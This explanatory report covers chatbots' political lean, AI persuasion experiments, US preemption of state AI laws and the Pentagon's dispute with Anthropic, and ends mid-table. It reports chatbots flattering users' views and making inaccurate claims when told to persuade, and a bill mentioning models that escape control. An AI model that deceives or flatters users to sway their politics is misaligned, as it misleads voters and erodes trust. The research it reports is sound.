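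In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round of user ratings, covering models released by late summer 2025. Users rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they placed Grok furthest left. Anthropic's test that autumn gave Grok 4 a nearly perfect score. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's test measures how fairly a model helps each side, while the user ratings measure how it answers when the user hasn't picked a side.

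Hall, a paid adviser to Meta, thinks companies should not grade their own models. He says AI graders often disagree with the public about what is slanted, and that the public wouldn't trust grades companies gave themselves anyway.

Hall admits that user ratings have their own weakness, because people may perceive a false answer as neutral. If most voters were wrong about crime rates, a correct answer could look biased to them. A model can also be too neutral. In February 2024, Gemini gave no definite answer when asked whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done society more harm, and Google quickly corrected it.

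### Newer models

In June 2026, The Washington Post put questions from the Westwood study to six newer models, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results for each model. The table shows them beside Anthropic's scores for earlier models from the same companies.

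| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 80% |
| DeepSeek | not tested | V4 Pro: 70% |
| Gab | not tested | Arya: 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.8: 43% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% |

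GPT-5.5 favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and replacing the electoral college with a popular vote, and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

Anthropic has a point, because 30 words leave little room for a second view, and the same model might well add one in a longer answer. But Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the other models could have done so too.

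It is also debatable whether Gemini's approach is right. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The test marks a model that argues only against conquest as one-sided, though many conservatives would agree with that position. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

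These objections cast more doubt on the size of the lean than on its direction. Questionnaires, user ratings and the Post's test all put most models on the left. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released new models, so the percentages are somewhat out of date.

### Where the slant comes from

At Samford, Vance blamed the politics of the people who build the models. That doesn't seem to fully explain chatbots' political lean, because it would also lead us to expect Musk's Grok and Gab's Arya to lean right. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as having "conservative principles", but half of Arya's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments.

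The text that models learn from is a more likely explanation for why so many of them lean the same way. Developers train them on writing from the internet, which over-represents some kinds of people, and choose what to include. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their output.

The text available to AI models can lead them to favour a party without anyone intending it. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models to recommend a Japanese party to invented voters with different policy views. For left-leaning voters, all five converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held identical positions on those issues. Miyazaki and Hall traced this to the information available to the models, and found the same pattern in more powerful models in March 2026.

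After this first stage of training, companies pay raters to compare the model's answers, then train it towards the ones the raters prefer. Raters with similar politics could introduce a slant without noticing. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which probably encourages the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel describe.

Developers have the most direct control through the system prompt, a set of written instructions that a model receives before every conversation and that a company can rewrite in an afternoon. Anthropic also rewards Claude during training for matching written descriptions of character, including one that nobody should be able to tell whether it is conservative or liberal. Such methods can reduce a slant or create one. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public views, and The Decoder infers that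 somebody at xAI intervened. That inference is plausible but is based on only one topic.

Vance's explanation has some basis, since developers choose the data, the raters and the instructions. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) reports on research that found models tend to adopt the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. But the American models' shared lean could have arisen without anyone intending it, and Gemini's results suggest that a company can remove much of it if it tries.

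### Chatbots told to persuade

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested whether chatbots can change political views. In the *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with the chatbot.

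Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that the conversations increased support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2–3 points, and that roughly a third of that remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that when the chatbots focused on policy, the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

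The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections there, and opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment.

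Most people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote against them, so a shift of 3.9 points in preference does not mean that 3.9% of voters switched sides. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one participant in 25 in the US, and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a changed voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. If a campaign could get one American voter in 20 into such a conversation, and one in 25 of those changed their minds, it would affect 0.2% of voters. That could matter in a very close state, unless the other side did the same.

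The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), is about what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

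Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and the most persuasive was giving people a lot of facts. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible.

However, the chatbots' claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

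The false claims do not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand thinks chatbots make false claims because, when asked for a great many facts, they eventually run out of good ones. In Lin's experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. Conservatives could reasonably count that as a further disadvantage.

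The *Science* paper also bears on Vance's worry about surveillance. Giving a model information about the person, such as their age, party and existing opinion, increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. So a chatbot doesn't need personal information about a voter to persuade them. But the researchers didn't test the detailed profiles that data brokers sell, and a campaign could still use those to decide whom to contact.

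### Chatbots against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

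The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won, by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when they made it write messages of about 50 words at human speed. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply, not from any special insight into people.

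In a final experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did by text. This matters because participants can change a number on a survey without giving anything up.

### Leaning is different from campaigning

These experiments all used chatbots instructed to persuade, and the *Nature* participants knew that the chatbot would try. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, but it may mention one argument and omit another, or choose a loaded word, when answering a user's question. A single answer presumably persuades much less than a nine-minute argument.

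A lean could still matter, for the reason Vance gave when he compared AI to Google. Campaigns have to find voters and hold their attention, while users come to chatbots on their own, often many times a week. Nearly half of Americans occasionally use AI for news, according to a March 2026 survey that Schaul cites, although few use it to understand politics directly. Accurate text can also influence people through what it emphasizes, and readers who don't expect persuasion have less reason to resist it.

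Suspicion does seem to help people resist a chatbot's persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they believed it was politically biased. Vance's speeches may therefore protect some conservatives against slanted answers, but they could also make them less likely to accept correct ones.

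Sycophancy also limits the danger. If chatbots give conservative answers to users who appear conservative, they are more likely to reinforce people's views than change them. People with no clear allegiance would then be the most exposed to influence, as in the search experiments with undecided voters.

Factual errors may be at least as serious a problem as political bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

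### The order on "woke AI"

Trump had responded to slanted chatbots before Vance's interview. His July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools." It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of a forbidden dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

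The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and obtain documents from the seller, such as its usage policy and a description of the model. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies on these documents and contract terms and doesn't set a score that a model must reach.

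Critics object that this lets officials decide what counts as neutral. In Free Systems, Hall wrote that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Because test results conflict, an official in late 2025 could have justified buying Grok by citing its 96% score on Anthropic's test, or rejecting it by citing the users who rated it furthest left. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would push AI to the right, and the order's choice of example gives some reason for that fear.

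The administration's answer, given in the order itself, is that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Companies can also comply by disclosing the instructions they give a model and its test results, without handing over its inner workings. This is a reasonable defence of the government's right to choose its own software, but it is less convincing about the effect on everyone else, because a developer that adjusts a model to keep a federal contract may sell the adjusted version to the public too.

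The word "intentionally" also leaves a large gap in the order. A model that leans left only because of its training text arguably complies, even if its answers are more one-sided than those of a model whose developer gave it a political instruction.

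## What would unified AI rules do about company surveillance?

Unified AI rules would probably do little to limit company surveillance, judging by the proposals so far. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to affirm limits on collecting children's data, but it proposed none on what companies may learn about adults. The leading bill in Congress deals with catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, and would leave most state privacy rules in place. The White House plan is riskier for privacy than the bill, because it would stop states from restricting some uses of AI and would not replace those restrictions with a federal rule.

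### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it overrides. If Congress doesn't, a court may still decide that the statute overrides a state law, for instance because a company can't obey both.

The effect on the public depends on what Congress enacts in place of the state laws. Suppose a state requires employers to tell staff when AI software scores their keystrokes, and also lets staff challenge the score. Congress could make notice a national floor, which would let the state keep its stricter rule. It could instead make notice a ceiling, requiring it nationwide but barring states from going further. Workers in states with no law would gain a right to notice, but workers in this state would lose their right to challenge the score. Or Congress could bar states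 from regulating the software and set no rule of its own, leaving workers with neither right.

Congress deliberately did something close to the last of these with air fares in 1978, when it began phasing out federal control of fares and also barred states from regulating them. Politicians can use "one national standard" to mean either a ceiling or a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them, so voters can learn little from the phrase about what protection they would have.

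### The failed bans of 2025

The first major attempt at AI preemption was a provision in a budget bill the House passed in May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI or automated decision systems, and it set no federal limits on AI surveillance to replace them. Vance defended the provision on Theo Von's podcast. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

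By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An attempt to add it to the annual defence bill also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

### The December order

Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, part of the money left in a $42.45 billion broadband programme, TechInformed reported. Trump told other agencies to consider giving grants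 only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.

None of this cancels a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but an executive order mainly instructs federal officials. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order is consistent with his view, since it directs the task force to go to court and Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress.

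The order suggests challenging state AI laws in those lawsuits on grounds that include unconstitutionally regulating commerce between states. That is a hard case to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states.

Another argument relies on the FTC's power to punish deception. Suppose hiring software recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and the vendor adjusts the scores to comply with a state law against algorithmic discrimination. Under the administration's theory, the original scores are truthful and the adjusted ones may be false. If supplying false scores is deceptive under federal law, the vendor can't obey both laws, and the federal law overrides the state's.

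On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement along these lines. The statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory is also hard to apply to its own example, a hiring score. The score is a prediction, so it is hard to call one version true and the other false, and an adjusted score doesn't mislead an employer who knows about the adjustment. Courts wouldn't have to accept the FTC's reading, because a policy statement isn't a binding rule.

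But the administration can influence state law without winning in court. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state replaced it before any judge had ruled. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, is based on notice requirements. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have decided the outcome, since Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump's order.

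MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the White House has also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. The overall effect on the states seems limited. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order.

### The White House framework

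The White House published its proposals for Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 20 March 2026. None of its seven parts would limit what companies may learn about adults. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critical commentary, calls the four-page document "thin on details".

| Part | Main requests to Congress | Would it limit what companies learn about adults? |
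|---|---|---|
| I. Children | Give parents privacy controls, require age checks, affirm that existing limits on children's data apply to AI | No, the data limits cover only children |
| II. Communities | Protect households from higher electricity bills, speed up permits for AI infrastructure, fight AI scams | No |
| III. Creators | Consider protecting people from unauthorized AI replicas of their voice or likeness | No, it covers replicas and not data collection |
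| IV. Free speech | Stop the government from pressing AI providers to change content for partisan reasons | No, it restrains only the government |
| V. Innovation | Set up "sandboxes" for testing AI, open federal datasets for training, create no new AI regulator | No, and sandboxes could relax existing limits |
| VI. Workforce | Add AI to training programmes, study how AI changes jobs | No, and it doesn't mention monitoring at work |
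| VII. State laws | Override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" | No, and it could remove some state limits |

The age checks in Part I might reduce adults' privacy. A platform can't tell which of its users are children without checking everyone, so adults might have to show an identity document or let software scan their faces. However, the White House asked for "privacy protective" checks, and its example, a parent vouching for a child's age, would reveal much less.

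Part III comes closest to giving adults a new right over something personal, but it covers making replicas of people, while surveillance mostly involves finding out about them. It wouldn't apply to a call centre that analysed customers' voices to guess their mood, because that doesn't involve making replicas.

Vance's worry about slanted chatbots gets only slightly more attention. Part IV would protect AI providers from partisan pressure by the government, but it wouldn't stop a company from slanting its own chatbot.

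Part VII matters most for surveillance. According to Lawfare, it would bar states from regulating AI development, penalizing developers for other people's misuse of their models, or unduly burdening the use of AI for things that are lawful without it.

The rule about lawful activity is often reasonable. If a bank may calculate a loan payment with a spreadsheet, there is little reason to make it get a licence to do the same sum with AI. But a manager may also lawfully walk round an office and note who looks idle, and a shopkeeper may remember a customer's face. Under this rule, a state could find it hard to restrict software that does the same to 10,000 workers all day, or to every customer of a supermarket chain. The rule doesn't account for scale, although Schneier's main point about AI was that it makes watching everyone affordable.

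The word "unduly" leaves courts some discretion. States could also keep enforcing "laws of general applicability", including consumer protection laws, so a privacy law that covered all software would probably survive. State legislators who wanted to restrict AI surveillance under the framework would therefore be safest passing a general law that doesn't mention AI.

### The bills in 2026

Blackburn, who led the vote against the 2025 ban, released her own preemption draft in March 2026. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would limit state regulation of AI development but keep some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

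Her draft comes closer to Vance's concern than the White House framework does. According to a summary from her office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also require platforms to regularly assess how their "data practices" contribute to psychological, financial and other harms. Those assessments could expose some harmful profiling. But the summary lists both duties under protecting children, and a company can complete a risk assessment and keep collecting the same data.

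In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the Great American AI Act. Its main concession to industry is a proposed three-year preemption of state laws, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could displace several state laws that impose duties on developers.

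Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. A leading House Democrat also undercut the draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, undergo yearly independent audits and report serious incidents. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, initially for up to 45 days.

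The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to help with a weapon, commit certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A company could profile every adult in America without creating a risk that meets this definition.

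The bill's preemption is correspondingly narrow. States couldn't impose new duties on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, getting outside audits of those risks, or reporting incidents. The main targets are California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. States could still use privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws to regulate companies that use AI, as long as those laws don't impose duties on developers about how they build, train, test or release models.

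That last condition could cause trouble for companies that both build and use AI. Suppose a state barred Google from training its models on users' e-mails. The rule would impose a duty on a developer regarding training, so the clause protecting state privacy laws wouldn't cover it. The rule should still stand, because the bill preempts only duties in its three areas, and e-mail privacy isn't one of them. But Google could dispute that, and Broadband Breakfast lists the possibility that courts will read "developer" broadly among the open questions.

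The FRONTIER Act also only partly gives Vance what he wanted. It would prevent SB 53 from becoming the national standard by default, but it borrows heavily from that law, including its computing threshold and its figures for deaths and damage. It does not fit his "Trojan horse" suspicion very well either, because its strictest duties fall on the biggest developers.

Senators have been working on a separate plan. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that override could reach much further into state laws on monitoring and automated decisions than the FRONTIER Act's would.

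By late November 2026, Congress had passed no preemption law. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and another committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Trahan has already called for a change. A new summary she published on 19 November describes "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

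Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party shouldn't wait until 2028 to provide them. But Trump can veto a bill, as the Cato Institute's Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), so a new law before 2029 would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

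The focus on catastrophic risk may make privacy legislation harder to pass. Preemption is one of the few things Republicans and AI companies want badly enough to accept new rules in return. If Democrats trade broad preemption for safety audits, they will have less to offer when they next ask for limits on data brokers or employee scoring.

### What would happen to state laws on AI decisions?

Colorado's original 2024 act was the most ambitious state law on automated decisions. It was meant to stop AI from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring and medical care, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. It placed duties on AI developers and the companies using their systems, and would have let people appeal against unfavourable decisions.

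The White House plan would probably have overridden the duties Colorado's original law placed on developers and threatened many of its other duties, since an employer may lawfully reject an applicant when no AI is involved. Colorado's replacement law has a better chance of surviving, because a duty to notify people is a lighter burden. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't affect either version of the law, since unfair hiring isn't a catastrophic risk.

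An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. The ban on discrimination would probably survive the White House framework, because discrimination is also illegal without AI. The duty to tell workers is at greater risk, since it applies only to employers who use AI. Both should survive the FRONTIER Act, which expressly allows states to regulate users of AI through civil rights law.

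California's rules on automated decisions come closest to addressing Vance's complaint about scores that nobody understands. From January 2027, companies that let software replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. Companies must also assess the privacy risks before they systematically observe employees and use software to infer things like their performance or health.

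These rules are part of a general privacy law and cover automated technology whether or not it counts as AI, which should help them under the framework. The administration could reply that most of the software they cover is now AI. The FRONTIER Act would not affect them, but the separate SECURE Data Act might, because it would broadly override state privacy rules.

If a shop refused to sell someone a beer because of an AI score, these laws would offer little help, since buying a beer is unlikely to count as a significant decision. Texas bans social scoring, but only by government agencies. Nothing in the White House framework would fill that gap.

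### One standard or many?

The first argument for a single standard is cost. In the December order, the administration argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". For example, a small company that sells hiring software in 20 states and pays lawyers $10,000 per state to check that it complies would spend $200,000. That is a tenth of revenue for a company with $2 million in sales, but a trivial sum for Google.

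This argument supports uniform rules, though, and a strict national rule would be as uniform as a weak one. It also gives the FRONTIER Act little support. The bill's threshold for a large developer is $1 billion in spending on AI development, which a start-up that can't afford $200,000 in legal fees wouldn't meet. The bill would also leave the start-up's hiring software subject to the same 20 state laws.

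Legal certainty is a better argument for uniform rules on AI development than for uniform rules on surveillance. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily build one version for California and another for Texas. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Surveillance usually depends more on how a company uses a model. An employer in Denver can switch off emotion tracking for its Colorado staff without retraining the software.

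Supporters also say that a patchwork of rules would hold the country back against China. The R Street Institute, in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, links a single standard to winning a growing "AI Cold War". Delays to the most advanced models could matter in that contest, but requiring a supermarket to explain its customer profiles seems less likely to make America fall behind. China has had a national privacy law since 2021 that restricts how companies make automated decisions and set personalized prices, though it does little to restrain the state.

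The simplest argument for state laws is that they already exist. Carson said state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. Public Citizen, a consumer group, similarly warned in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the June draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. Even a three-year ban would matter because many of the practices that states want to regulate are already in use.

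Critics of state regulation can reply that states also make mistakes. Colorado passed its act in 2024, postponed it and then replaced it, so companies spent two years preparing for requirements that never took effect. Critics can also argue that Congress will never act unless companies get preemption in return. That is a good reason to include preemption in a law that also protects people, but not to preempt state laws first, because companies that no longer had to worry about the states would have less reason to support a federal law.

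Floor preemption would avoid most of the harm to privacy, but it would lose much of the uniformity that makes preemption attractive to business. Someone would also have to decide which state laws were "more protective". For example, federal law might require companies to get consent before inferring a worker's health, while a state banned the inference altogether. The state's rule would be stricter, but a worker who wanted an early warning of illness might not feel better protected. And because California could keep its stricter rules, companies might still adopt them nationwide, which Vance told MacCallum he wanted to avoid.

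## How does the concern fit with the government's own use of AI surveillance?

Vance's concern about companies is hard to separate from his own government's surveillance, because federal agencies buy some of the data that companies collect. The FBI director confirmed this to senators a month after Vance's Fox interview. Ten days after the interview, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Critics also point to Vance's ties to Peter Thiel, whose company Palantir helps federal agencies search and combine their records.

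### Buying records instead of demanding them

At a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the FBI director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. According to FedScoop (2026), Patel answered that the bureau "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information in ways consistent with the Constitution and federal law. He said the purchases had produced "valuable intelligence", according to The Washington Times (2026), which added that his answer reversed what his predecessor told Congress in 2023.

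The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, said at the hearing that his agency also buys commercial data, CyberInsider reported. Wyden said in a speech that month that the nominee to run the National Security Agency would not commit to the agency's past policy of not buying Americans' location data (*Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, 2026).

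Buying location data lets an agency avoid getting a warrant. Suppose FBI agents want to know who attends a particular mosque. If they demanded location records from a phone company, they would normally need a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that collecting as little as seven days of such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment (*Every Phone Leaves a Trail*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, 2026). To get the warrant, they would have to show a judge probable cause to believe the records contained evidence of a crime, and attending a mosque isn't a crime.

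The agents could instead ask Google which phones were near the mosque during Friday prayers, using an order that police call a geofence warrant. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that getting location data this way is also a search. *Chatrie* involved only a few hours of records, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), so the agents couldn't avoid the rule by requesting data for only a short period.

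The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally stops phone companies and e-mail providers from voluntarily giving or selling customers' records to the government. But the Act doesn't usually cover a data broker that got its records from a source such as a weather app, and the broker may well have acquired them lawfully. The FTC's 2024 settlement with Gravy Analytics restricted the broker's sales of sensitive location data but made a limited exception for national security and law enforcement.

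The agents can therefore buy the records, and it is unsettled whether the Fourth Amendment applies when they do. Defenders can argue that nobody forced the broker to sell and that an advertiser could have bought the same data. The Washington Times reported that Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, defended the FBI's purchases as fair game. Both sides can cite *Chatrie*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), and a purchase isn't a demand. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quoted her as writing that using a phone in ordinary ways doesn't amount to sharing private information, "which then can be freely passed on to the government". That reasoning fits purchases rather well. Patel testified before the ruling, and his claim that the purchases are constitutional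 is probably harder to defend now.

Once the agents have the records, they can have AI analyse them. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave a similar example. A model could infer that someone belongs to a mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its social media posts and their phone's location during services. Like Schneier, he argued that the cost of surveillance once protected people. He also worried that officials would approve a model's conclusions without checking them. Someone the FBI prosecuted could challenge the evidence if they found out where it came from, but someone it only added to a list would probably never know.

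Congress has come close to restricting these purchases. In 2024 the House voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect, but the bill didn't become law. On 13 March 2026, Wyden and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill that would require agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' personal data, CyberInsider reported.

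Supporters of the purchases can fairly ask why the FBI should have less access than an advertiser. One answer is that the FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. Tom Uren argued in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* (2026) that the risk of the government abusing bought data had once been theoretical but now felt "more immediate". Such abuse can be ordinary, as when police officers used plate readers to look up ex-partners. Congress could also stop apps and brokers from selling precise location data to anyone, which would address Vance's worry about companies and leave the FBI with much less to buy.

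### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the government may do with AI once it has the data. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California's August ruling in one of two resulting cases.

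Much of the argument over surveillance was about the word "lawful". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right about the law, Anthropic's restriction banned only what was already illegal, and the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting it.

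Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI, and that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases support this point. If Pentagon analysts used Claude to profile millions of Americans from bought records, the department could call that lawful analysis while Anthropic called it mass surveillance. PPC Land reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said one Pentagon draft appeared to accept his terms but added exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate".

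The Pentagon objected more generally that a supplier should not control military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. That is a serious problem during an attack, but much less of one for domestic surveillance, which agencies can usually plan well in advance.

On 24 February, a week after Vance spoke to MacCallum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

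Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later described a narrower ban, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from Wiley Rein.

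Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
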